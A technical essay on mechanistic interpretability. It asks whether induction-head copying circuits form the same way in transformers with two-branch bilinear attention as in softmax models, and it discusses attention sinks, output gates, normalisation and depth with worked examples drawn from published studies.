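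The closest studies don't fill the gap. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tracked how well their two-layer model learned common token sequences, but reported no induction measure. The project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* lists induction heads as one of the known mechanisms worth studying, but its early results concern links between particular words. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trains two-layer transformers on an induction task with several kinds of attention, but the outcome it compares is the share of heads that act as attention sinks.

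The field is small, which may explain the gap. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) counts only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse the multilinear structure of language models directly. Riggs has since written that he can't yet interpret a model of this kind as large as GPT-2 small.

We can't infer induction from the loss at the end of training. Suppose that induction lowers the loss by 1 on 5% of tokens and has no effect on the rest. A model without induction could reach the same average loss by lowering its loss by 0.053 on each of the other tokens, perhaps by learning more about which words commonly go together.

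Names and phrases recur often in web text, though, so a model with hundreds of millions of parameters would be unlikely to come this close to softmax's loss without copying from context at all. The matching loss is therefore some evidence that two-branch models copy, but hardly any evidence of how they do it, since different circuits can make equally good predictions.

### What Riggs expects to carry over

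Riggs later responded to the worry that findings about these models won't generalise to the models people use. He expects findings to carry over more readily between bilinear layers and SwiGLU than between two-branch and softmax attention.

Riggs notes that bilinear and SwiGLU feed-forward layers differ only by the swish function, and that neither has a global Lipschitz constant, meaning a fixed limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Doubling the input to a bilinear layer quadruples its output, and SwiGLU does nearly the same when the inputs to swish are large and positive. The output of a ReLU layer without biases only doubles. Riggs therefore suspects that some results from ordinary feed-forward layers, such as the finding that one can fine-tune a model to work without normalisation, might not hold for SwiGLU models. On this view, a bilinear layer may be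 a better stand-in for SwiGLU than a ReLU layer is.

His own performance comparison supports him, and so does *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, which reports that bilinear layers reached the same loss as SwiGLU for the same training time, and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. As with attention, similar loss doesn't establish that the circuits are similar, but here the formulas also give us a reason to expect it.

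Riggs says that two-branch attention produces denser patterns than softmax, with weight spread over more positions, and that this suits tasks such as chess and Othello better. He gives no measurements or citation for either claim.

The claim about density is plausible, because a two-branch head can't sharpen its pattern by scaling up its scores. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* provides related evidence from another kind of attention without normalisation. It compares two 7-billion-parameter models with the same settings and computing budget, one using softmax and the other passing each score through a sigmoid without dividing by the sum. The softmax model had significantly sparser attention outputs. This is weak support for a claim about two-branch attention, because sigmoid weights can't be negative and each depends on only one score.

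Neither claim is much evidence about induction. A head with a dense pattern can still copy well, as in the thousand-token example. Attending broadly might help in a board game, where a legal or good move can depend on many squares at once, but induction needs only one or a few earlier positions.

### What a feed-forward layer can do for copying

A feed-forward layer receives only the residual stream at its own position. In the sequences A B C A and A Z C A, the stream at position 4 is identical until an attention head moves information there from earlier positions. Before that happens, a feed-forward layer at position 4 must give the same output for both sequences, although the first should continue with B and the second with Z. This holds for ReLU, bilinear and SwiGLU layers of any width.

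Plain induction doesn't need feed-forward layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains two attention layers, with one head each, to recall the label that followed an item earlier in the input. It leaves out feed-forward layers as "neither necessary nor useful" for the task. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove that two softmax attention layers with one head each, also without feed-forward layers, can approximate the induction rule with an error that doesn't grow with the length of the input.

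Feed-forward layers become useful when the head needs a more flexible idea of a match. Wang and colleagues consider any well-behaved function $g(u,v)$ that measures how similar two short stretches of text are. One can approximate such a function by a sum of products:

$$g(u,v) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k\, \phi_k(u)\, \psi_k(v)$$

The feed-forward layer computes the features $\phi_k$ and $\psi_k$ at each position, and the induction head combines them with an ordinary dot product, so the head could match synonyms or even antonyms. Part of the error bound shrinks as the feed-forward layer gets wider but grows as the input gets longer. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and it covers softmax attention with a standard feed-forward layer. The factorisation needs only a dot product, so each branch of a two-branch head could also use it.

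For example, take the input "Mar tin Kay … Aus tin Lee … Mar tin", where spaces separate tokens. A head that matches only "tin" finds both "Kay" and "Lee". If heads in the first layer have recorded the last two tokens at every position, a hidden unit in a bilinear layer can multiply a detector for "tin" by a detector for "Mar". The product is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, and the induction head can use it to find only "Kay". This would also let a two-branch head match three tokens, which it can't do just by multiplying its branches. One branch could compare the pair and the other the third token.

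Feed-forward layers can also change what the model does with a token after a head has fetched it. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit in which a bilinear layer raises the model's scores for words such as "good" when a negation such as "not" occurs with negative sentiment. They chose this example by hand, and it involves no induction, but a layer could adjust a copied token in the same way.

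They found the circuit by writing the layer's output in a chosen direction as a sum of squares:

$$x^{T} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

If a layer multiplies two features $n$ and $s$, then $ns = \tfrac14\left[(n+s)^2 - (n-s)^2\right]$, so we should see one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The negation circuit has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Either feature alone activates both terms, which cancel, while the two together activate mainly the positive one. The activation calculated from these two terms alone correlates with the output feature's actual activation at 0.66, and at 0.76 when the feature is strongly active.

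In large language models, attention heads still retrieve the information from earlier in the context. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports an experiment in which a model continues a random walk on a graph. Ablating the heads in induction circuits hurt performance much more than ablating random heads.

### From bilinear layers to SwiGLU

The two layers differ most when the input to swish is negative. For a single hidden unit:

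| $Lx$ | $Rx$ | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 4 | −4 | −16 | −15.7 |
| −4 | 4 | −16 | −0.3 |
| −4 | −4 | 16 | 0.3 |

A bilinear unit responds equally to an input and its negative, whereas SwiGLU outputs almost nothing when $Lx$ is strongly negative. Riggs argues that both layers favour storing two mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, since the product can have either sign. SwiGLU can still do this, but it can freely use only the sign of $Rx$. When $Lx$ is near zero, $\mathrm{swish}(Lx) \approx Lx/2$, so SwiGLU behaves like a bilinear layer with half the output, and the output matrix can make up the factor of two.

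Swapping one layer for the other should leave the core of an induction circuit intact, because the model can still retrieve B the same way and gains no new way to do so.

However, the features that the heads compare may change. Suppose a layer with many random hidden units encodes pairs of tokens, and the induction head takes the dot product of two encodings. Assume orthogonal token vectors and standard normal projections. With bilinear units, two pairs that share only one token score zero on average. With SwiGLU, they average about 12% of the score for a full match if the shared token is the one that $R$ reads, because swish has a positive average. Training could remove this difference, but it could also make a SwiGLU model score partial matches higher or move some of the matching into another layer.

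The swap also affects how we can study the circuit. With bilinear layers, the path from the previous-token head through a feed-forward layer to the induction head's scores is a polynomial, apart from any normalisation, so we can multiply it out from the weights. With SwiGLU, we have to approximate that path or run the model on text. A weight-based test might therefore find the circuit in one model and miss it in the other, even when both copy in the same way.

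## What changes when attention weights need not sum to one?

Softmax makes positions compete, because any weight that one position gains must come from the others. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first position's score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, the weights become 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. The other two scores haven't changed, but each of those positions has lost a third of its weight. In general, for two different positions $j$ and $k$,

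$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = -a_{ij}\,a_{ik}$$

which is always negative. In two-branch attention the same derivative is zero. Some features of the softmax induction circuit depend on this competition, while others would be necessary under any kind of attention.

### What a single layer can compute

Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models without feed-forward layers as sets of skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if the current token is Y and X appeared earlier, change the logit of Z by this much". One can read the strength of each rule from the QK and OV circuits. They acknowledge in a footnote that softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the other tokens, but the skip-trigram description ignores this.

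A small example shows what it misses. Suppose that the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the fourth letter. Knowing only one of the first two letters doesn't help, because T and F remain equally likely. Adding up skip-trigrams doesn't help either. Let $f$ be the amount by which the first letter favours T over F, and $g$ the amount for the second letter, including any constant contribution from Q. The four strings require

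$$f(A)+g(C)>0,\quad f(B)+g(D)>0,\quad f(A)+g(D)<0,\quad f(B)+g(C)<0$$

The first two conditions add up to $f(A)+f(B)+g(C)+g(D)>0$, and the last two say that the same sum is negative.

Two softmax heads in one layer can solve the task. The first head gives B a score of 12, C and D a score of 6, and A and Q a score of 0. Its OV circuit writes T for C, F for D and nothing for the other letters. After ACQ, the head puts 0.995 of its weight on C and writes T. After BCQ, it puts nearly all its weight on B and only 0.002 on C, so it writes almost nothing. The second head swaps the roles of A and B, and writes F for C and T for D.

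This works only because B takes weight away from C. In a two-branch head, the weight on C depends only on Q, C and the distance between them, so it is the same after ACQ and BCQ. A one-layer two-branch model without feed-forward layers therefore adds up independent contributions from each position and cannot solve the task with any number of heads. Rescaling the residual stream to a standard length before the unembedding doesn't help, because it can't change which of two logits is larger. The skip-trigram description is only an approximation for softmax models, but it is exact for these two-branch models if the strength of each rule may vary with distance.

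Competition between positions also helps an induction head choose between good and poor matches. Suppose a softmax head gives a score of 12 to a position that matches the last two tokens (a full match), 6 to one that matches only the current token (a partial match), and 0 to ten others. The partial match gets 0.002 of the weight when there is a full match and 0.98 when there isn't. In the two-branch head from the earlier example, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for two, one and no matches, a partial match always gets 0.1. It is ten times weaker than a full match even when it is the best match available, and it still contributes when there is a better one. A later layer could correct for this, but the head alone can't.

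Softmax also allows a token to switch a head off. A head that predicts related nouns in news articles might attend to Python keywords whenever they appear and write nothing. Someone who read its noun rules from the weights would not notice that those rules stop applying inside source code. In a two-branch model, a keyword elsewhere in the context can't directly reduce the weight on a noun. An earlier layer would first have to record, at the current position or the noun's, that the text is code.

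### Why training concentrates softmax weights

Trained softmax heads often put most of their weight on one position, although softmax can also spread weight evenly. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion argue that training produces this concentration even when the task doesn't require it.

They analyse a simplified head with output $V\sigma(a)$, where $a$ is a list of scores, $\sigma$ is softmax and $V$ contains a value vector for each position. Training can change all the scores and value vectors freely. The loss rewards an output that points in a fixed direction $\beta_*$:

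$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+e^{-\beta_*\cdot V\sigma(a)}\right)$$

Spreading the weight over many good value vectors would satisfy this loss as well as putting it all on one. Let $s_i$ be the weight on position $i$ and $u_i$ the component of its value vector along $\beta_*$. If $\beta_*$ has length 1, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) changes them at the rates

$$\dot u_i = \gamma\, s_i, \qquad \dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big)$$

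where $\gamma$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. A position's score rises if its value vector is better than the weighted average and falls if it is worse. Meanwhile, positions with more weight improve their value vectors faster. Suppose three positions start with equal weights and with $u$ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first score rises, the third falls and the second stays still for an instant, until the first position pulls the average above it.

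Varre and colleagues prove that if the scores start equal and the $u_i$ all differ, the positions keep their order and the largest weight converges to one. This can take a long time, because their upper bound on the other weights relative to the largest shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss, the model reaches its target too quickly for the weights to concentrate fully. In simulations, the weights were sparser on regression problems where training converged more slowly.

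The proof assumes that the gradient always points along $\beta_*$ and that training can adjust each score and value vector separately, whereas in a transformer all positions share the same weight matrices. The simplified model still offers an explanation for attention sinks. If a head needs to write the same vector at every position, the attention weights at every position can converge on the same token, even though a spread-out pattern could also write that vector.

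Varre and colleagues tested for this tendency in a classification task that didn't require it. Every token in an input was enough to identify the correct label, so any attention pattern would work. They then swapped the most heavily weighted token for the corresponding token from an input with a different label. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this single swap easily reversed the prediction. The effect faded in models with more heads and layers, where different heads concentrated on different tokens.

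The average in the equation for $\dot a_i$ appears because softmax divides by a sum. A sigmoid applied to each score separately produces no average, and in the simulations it didn't drive the weights towards a single position. But dividing by a sum isn't always enough to concentrate the weights fully. If they are $f(a_i)/\sum_j f(a_j)$, then $f(x)=x$ typically fails to do so, whereas $f(x)=x^2$ can succeed.

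These results don't cover two-branch attention, where the multiplication could have a similar effect without any division. Suppose, in the same simplified model, that each position's weight is the product of two adjustable scores. If both scores and $u_i$ start at the same positive value $x_i$, they remain equal and follow

$$\dot x_i = \gamma\, x_i^2$$

Larger values therefore grow disproportionately fast. If two positions start at 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 0.09 and 0.04. When the first reaches 3, the second has reached only 0.5, so the weights are 9 and 0.25 and their ratio has risen from 2.25 to 36. The second never exceeds 0.6, however long training continues. With a single unnormalised score, both positions would grow by the same factor and their ratio would stay at 1.5.

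So the lack of division doesn't guarantee that two-branch attention stays spread out. However, the calculation depends on a convenient starting point, and Riggs's remark that two-branch models have denser patterns suggests that their attention does stay spread out. Settling the question requires measurements of trained heads.

### Induction with and without attention sinks

Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with several kinds of attention on an induction task. Each 13-token input consisted of a start marker, a run of random tokens, a cue that pointed to one of them, and the token that had come after the one cued. The model had to predict this last token. In some versions the cue repeated the earlier token. In the main comparison it was a separate symbol that always stood for that token, so the head also had to learn which symbol went with which token.

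The models had a width of 128, feed-forward layers, layer normalisation and one, two, four or eight heads per layer. Each trained on 100,000 sequences for ten epochs, and the main comparison used five random seeds. The kinds of attention included softmax, sigmoid and linear attention, which uses the score itself as the weight. Varre and colleagues tested every kind with and without normalising the weights, except softmax, which always divides by a sum.

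The experiment kept only runs that exceeded 95% accuracy on the induction token, so its results can't establish which kind of attention learns induction most reliably. They do show that sigmoid and linear attention can solve the task without normalising the weights. This is the closest available evidence on two-branch attention, which the experiment didn't test. However, the short inputs and the vocabulary of about 50 ordinary tokens make the task easier, because a head has few non-matching positions to suppress.

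A second-layer head counted as a sink head if it put more than 90% of its total weight on the start marker, on average over the random tokens. Sinks formed clearly under softmax but not under unnormalised sigmoid or linear attention. Types of attention with positive, normalised weights consistently had more sink heads than the others. The results appear as charts without printed values, so the ranking is more reliable than any estimate of the size of the difference.

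The measure is also less reliable for linear attention, where weights can be negative. If the start marker has a weight of −1 and the other positions add up to 0.9, the total is −0.1 and the marker's "share" is 10. Varre and colleagues limit the average share to between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make the individual ratios meaningful. Softmax and sigmoid weights are always positive, so comparing them doesn't raise this problem.

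The training objective also mattered. In one set of runs, Varre and colleagues included a loss on the random tokens, weighted at a fifth of the induction loss. The best prediction for these tokens is always uniform, and a head can help keep it that way by attending to a fixed position. When they removed this loss, the heads duplicated one another and almost no sinks formed under any kind of attention, including softmax. Sinks in this task therefore depend on both the normalisation and a reason to keep the output steady when there is nothing to copy.

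The 7-billion-parameter softmax and sigmoid models described earlier differ in the same direction, but that comparison doesn't show whether the concentrated heads perform induction.

### Learning to attend to the previous token

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the step before matching. They trained a single attention head to output the previous token at every position, which is the job of the previous-token head in an induction circuit. The inputs were 25-token sequences from a vocabulary of five, and the head could attend in both directions.

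Their linear attention has one set of scores and divides each score by the sequence length. It is therefore not two-branch attention, although it also lacks the exponential and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. They describe both kinds of attention as a mixture of two patterns. In simplified notation, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m}{L} + c\,[\,j=i-1\,]$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $m$ is the amount of uniform attention and $c$ is the extra weight on the previous token. The bracket equals 1 for the previous token and 0 otherwise. Under softmax, $m + c = 1$, so copying can grow only at the expense of uniform attention. Under linear attention, $m$ and $c$ can vary independently.

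This constraint also affects the starting point. If all scores are zero, a softmax head attends equally to every position, whereas a linear head doesn't contribute anything. The linear head must first learn to attend at all. Lavie and colleagues trained separate models on different amounts of data and found the following patterns:

| Training sequences | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
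| 20 | uniform | contributes nothing |
| 100 | uniform | uniform |
| about 300 | abrupt jump to the previous token | previous-token pattern begins to appear |
| 800 | previous token | sharp previous-token pattern |

The softmax loss dropped suddenly at around 300 sequences. In their theory, uniform attention and copying are competing solutions. Uniform attention is better until there is enough data, and then the optimum switches to copying without passing through a series of intermediate optima. Linear attention improved early, when it began to attend uniformly, then plateaued before gradually shifting to copying. Their formula predicts the early change at about 23 sequences, but they describe it as occurring near 100 in the experiments.

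The jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, not during a single training run. At this sequence length, both kinds of attention needed a similar amount of data to begin copying. The theory predicts the change for linear attention at about 322 sequences. For long sequences, it predicts that the required data grows as $L\ln^2 L$ for softmax and as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ for linear attention, where $V$ is now the vocabulary size. Softmax should therefore need less data than linear attention when sequences are long.

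Softmax also trained more reliably. When Lavie and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, all softmax runs reached the best solution, but some linear runs got stuck at a higher loss. The reported Adam results exclude those runs. The signs of $m$ and $c$ may partly explain the difference. In the linear model, reversing both signs leaves the fit unchanged, and reversing only one changes it relatively little, so a run could settle on the wrong combination. Softmax rules out these alternatives because its weights can't be negative.

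A two-branch head would also start close to zero, but its learning curve could look different. In the simplified equation $\dot x = \gamma x^2$ with a constant $\gamma$, a value growing from 0.01 to 1 stays below 0.02 for half of the time. With a single score, it stays below 0.02 for 15% of the time. Two-branch attention might therefore learn the previous-token step after a long plateau, even if the softmax transition has no counterpart in it. Testing this would require training a two-branch model on the same copying task.

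### What an output gate does to the sink

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so an induction head that finds no match still has to put its weight somewhere. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama look like pure sinks on ordinary text because they attend to the start marker. On repeated random tokens, the same heads become active, and their attention on induction targets reaches 0.84 to 0.93 during the second copy. Searching for induction heads using only ordinary text could therefore misclassify them as inactive.

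Attention to a sink switches a head off only if the sink has a short value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* makes this precise. Suppose a sink has at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $v_{\max}$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

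If a head puts 95% of its weight on the sink, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.01, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.063 long. If the sink's value vector has an ordinary length instead, the head writes roughly the same vector at every position that attends to the sink this strongly. Both kinds of sink occur in the image models this work examines, so a large weight on the first token doesn't by itself show that a head is inactive.

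An output gate gives the head another way to reduce its contribution. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* tested this in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the average share of attention on the first token and the perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better).

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
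|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number for each head's output | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, but always between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate and that gate depended on the current token and could nearly close. A gate that could at most halve the output left the sink almost unchanged. We would expect this pattern if much of the sink's role is to switch individual heads off at particular positions. The pattern doesn't rule out other roles, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found that gating removed the inactive kind of sink from image models but increased the kind that writes a shared vector.

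Positions still compete for attention after the sink disappears, because the gate acts only after softmax. The weight that used to go to the first token has to go to other tokens. When the gate is nearly closed, attention maps may therefore show strong attention to tokens that have little effect on the output. The standard prefix-matching score would count this attention in full, so measurements of induction in gated models should include the gate.

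Qiu and colleagues analyse performance, gate values and sinks, but not induction heads, and nobody seems to have published a circuit analysis of an output-gated language model since. The paper's long-context results show that gated models can still use distant information, but many different circuits could produce those results. On the long-context benchmark RULER, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, which is within the length they were trained on. After Qiu and colleagues stretched the positional encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated model 31.7.

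### Layer normalisation is a different operation

Softmax normalises the attention weights of one head at one position. Layer normalisation rescales a vector, whatever positions contributed to it. In the RMSNorm variant, a vector $z$ with $d$ entries becomes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)=\frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k z_k^2}}$$

apart from a learned scale for each entry and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its effect on an unnormalised attention head depends on where the model applies it.

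RMSNorm applied separately to each head's output cancels any positive factor that multiplies the whole output. The division in softmax is such a factor, so removing it would not change the result, though the exponential would still matter. Qiu and colleagues applied this normalization to ordinary softmax heads and reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847, with almost no extra parameters. They attribute the gain to the added non-linearity between the value and output matrices.

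A head whose output passes through RMSNorm can't switch itself off by attending to a sink. If a sink with a value vector of zero takes 99% of the weight, only the remaining 1% contributes to the head's output, and RMSNorm scales that small output back up to full length.

Per-head RMSNorm would remove a two-branch head's dependence on the number of matches. Three matches followed by B and one followed by C would give the same output as thirty and ten. The normalization would also restore a form of competition. In the four-string task, suppose C's value vector has length 1 and points towards T, while B's has length 100 and points in an unrelated direction. If both have the same attention weight, the share of the output that points towards T falls from nearly 1 after ACQ to about 0.01 after BCQ. With another head for the opposite case, a single layer could then solve the task. However, per-head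 RMSNorm wouldn't make the selection sharper, because it leaves the ratios between attention weights unchanged.

Most models apply layer normalisation to the residual stream instead, where a head's output shares the vector with everything else. Suppose that the stream has length 4 and an induction head adds a vector of length 1 for each match, at right angles to what is already there. After rescaling the total to length 1, the two components are:

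| Matches | Copied token | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.04 |

Repeated matches therefore outweigh everything else in the stream. Softmax prevents this by limiting the head's output before it enters the stream. A two-branch model could get similar protection from "sandwich" normalisation, which rescales each layer's output before adding it to the stream. Qiu and colleagues found that this made softmax models more stable. At a high learning rate, it lowered perplexity from 9.195 to 7.407.

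Layer normalisation doesn't recreate the attention sink, however. All the models in the induction experiment by Varre and colleagues used layer normalisation, but those with unnormalised sigmoid or linear attention formed no clear sinks.

### Which features come from the task?

The previous-token step appears to come from the task, because matching needs it with or without softmax. Varre and colleagues plotted only the second layer of their models because first-layer heads typically attended to the previous token. They observed this across several kinds of attention but don't report a separate measurement for each.

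The attention sink, a head's resting position on the start marker, has a different origin. It depends on softmax weights having to sum to one, and it nearly vanishes when the model has another way to reduce a head's output. A two-branch head can have small weights everywhere, so a missing sink would not count against induction in a two-branch model. A missing abrupt jump, like the one Lavie and colleagues found, would not count against it either, since linear attention learned the same previous-token pattern gradually.

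It is harder to determine what makes attention sharp. To copy the right token, the match must outweigh the other positions, but it doesn't need nearly all the weight, as the two-branch example with 1,000 non-matching positions showed. Softmax training can make attention sharper than the task needs. Multiplying two branches might do so too, so if we found equally sharp heads in both architectures, we still couldn't tell whether the task or the training dynamics had produced them.

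## How does depth change which components do the copying?

A softmax transformer with one attention layer copies by association. With two layers it can form the induction circuit, and with many layers it spreads copying over several partly overlapping heads. Depth therefore changes where we should look for induction, even if the attention rule stays the same.

### From one layer to two

A one-layer model relies on which tokens often followed the current one in its training data. If a text mentions the Duke of York and later contains "New", such a model may raise the logit of "York" even though "New York" never occurred in the text, whereas an induction head would not.

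A one-layer model can still improve a lot on repeated random tokens. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 65,536, or about 11.1. A head that attends evenly to a block of 50 different tokens and copies them all can at best narrow the guess to those 50, for a loss of about 3.9. A large drop in loss on a repeated string is therefore evidence of induction only if the loss falls well below that level.

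With two layers, the model can divide the work into three jobs: the previous-token step, matching, and sending the copied label to the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* isolates these jobs in a simplified softmax model trained on a label-recall task. When idealised training starts from zero weights, the weights can vary in only 19 ways, however large the model is. In the experiments, only three of these grew large, one for each job. Training only these three produced much the same learning curve. The time to form the circuit grew with the square of the context length.

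Adding more layers doesn't change the order in which previous-token heads and induction heads appear, with previous-token heads still coming first. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers on sequences of random vectors. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed copy of the vector that came after that earlier one. Some settings failed to converge, but the models that solved the task had previous-token heads in an earlier layer than their induction heads. This order held in both architectures, although Llama 3 uses SwiGLU in its feed-forward layers and GPT-2 doesn't.

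### Thirty-four models, and a transition that one layer lacks

In the founding study of induction across depths, Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 softmax models and performed more than 50,000 head ablations. Their small models had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward layers. Their full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model once and repeated the small-model experiments on a dataset of books.

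In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. In the same window, in-context learning, again measured between the 50th and the 500th token, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At 0.4 nats, the model's typical probability for the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The loss curve also had a visible bump. The one-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

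The changes in individual predictions also fit induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier appearances of "Mrs".

This doesn't show that induction heads caused the whole improvement. The transition could be when a model learns to connect heads across layers in general, which would allow other circuits to form at the same time. A one-layer model can't form those circuits either, so its lack of a transition is consistent with both explanations.

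### Moving the previous-token step into the keys

Olsson and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head. In the input A B C A, suppose $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$ and a query for A scores 1 against an unmixed key for A and 0 against any other unmixed key. The score is then 0.9 at position 2, where B follows A, and 0.1 at positions 1 and 4, which hold A. If the head multiplies its scores by 10, softmax gives position 2 almost 3,000 times the weight of position 1.

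With mixed keys, the one-layer model went through the transition and gained in-context learning. The two-layer model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Olsson and colleagues trained mixed-key models only at these two depths, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about large models.

The one-layer mixed-key model is an early test of whether the induction circuit depends on the architecture. Induction requires a key that identifies the preceding token. A previous-token head can provide this key, but in the mixed-key model the architecture provides it, and the short convolutions in Mamba-type models may do the same. Someone who searched the one-layer model for a previous-token head would find none and might wrongly conclude that it had no induction mechanism.

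The experiment shows that a different component can do the previous-token step. It doesn't test whether the matching step works without softmax, because the mixed-key models still used softmax to find the match.

### When can one layer be enough?

The usual claim that induction needs two layers depends on several assumptions about what a layer contains. Relaxing any of the following assumptions can make one layer enough.

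| One-layer design | Assumption it relaxes |
|---|---|
| Keys mixed with the previous position's key | A key describes only its own position |
| Two heads that run one after the other | Heads in a layer run in parallel |
| One attention layer plus a separate copy head at the output | Only attention layers retrieve earlier tokens |
| About two softmax heads for every possible distance | The number of heads doesn't grow with the context |

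A small, informal experiment tested the second design on repeating blocks of random tokens. Two parallel heads attended roughly one block back but never formed a real induction head, and their induction score stalled at about 0.06. When one head could read the other's output, induction appeared slightly earlier than in a two-layer model but ended up less sharp. Information in this last model still passes through two attention steps in sequence, even if we call it a one-layer model.

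The last design uses only ordinary parallel heads. For a given distance $d$, one head scores the position $d$ tokens back at 94, the position $d+1$ tokens back at 100, and all other positions far lower. It then subtracts 12 from the score of any position whose token matches the current one. If the token $d+1$ back doesn't match the current token, the head puts 0.998 of its weight there. If it does match, that position's score falls to 88, and the head instead puts 0.998 of its weight on the token $d$ back, which is the one to copy.

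A partner head always attends $d+1$ tokens back and writes the negative of the token there. The two heads' outputs nearly cancel unless there is a match, in which case the pair raises B and lowers A. The construction fails only when a token follows itself. One-layer induction is therefore possible with softmax attention, but it needs a pair of heads for every distance. A 512-token context would take about 1,000 heads, whereas the small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 per layer.

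### How the evidence weakens in larger models

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence separately for the claims that induction heads provide some or most of a model's in-context learning:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

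Ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. Feed-forward layers make ablations harder to interpret, because part of the effect may come from interactions between heads and those layers. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from the others.

The full-scale models had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots each during training, compared with 200 for the small ones. With so few snapshots, it is less surprising that two changes appear at the same time. The case for the largest models therefore relies on their resemblance to the small ones. Larger models also have more heads, so circuits that don't fit in a small model could account for part of the improvement.

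Ablating one head at a time can also hide redundancy. If two heads write similar information, removing one may change little, especially because the normalisation before the logits rescales what remains. This problem gets worse with depth if copying spreads over more heads.

Newer experiments provide causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples did most to strengthen a chosen induction head in each of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with those samples duplicated or excluded. Duplicating them made induction heads form sooner and improved in-context learning, while excluding them did the reverse. Duplicating or excluding random samples had no comparable effect on the heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge possible hidden confounders, since the same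 samples might improve in-context learning in other ways.

### Several routes for copying

In their 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test for induction but also do more abstract work. One copies text literally. Another attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. A third was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

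The translation head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. In a two-layer model, no attention layer follows the induction head. The copying score can therefore underestimate a head's role in a deep model, even with softmax attention.

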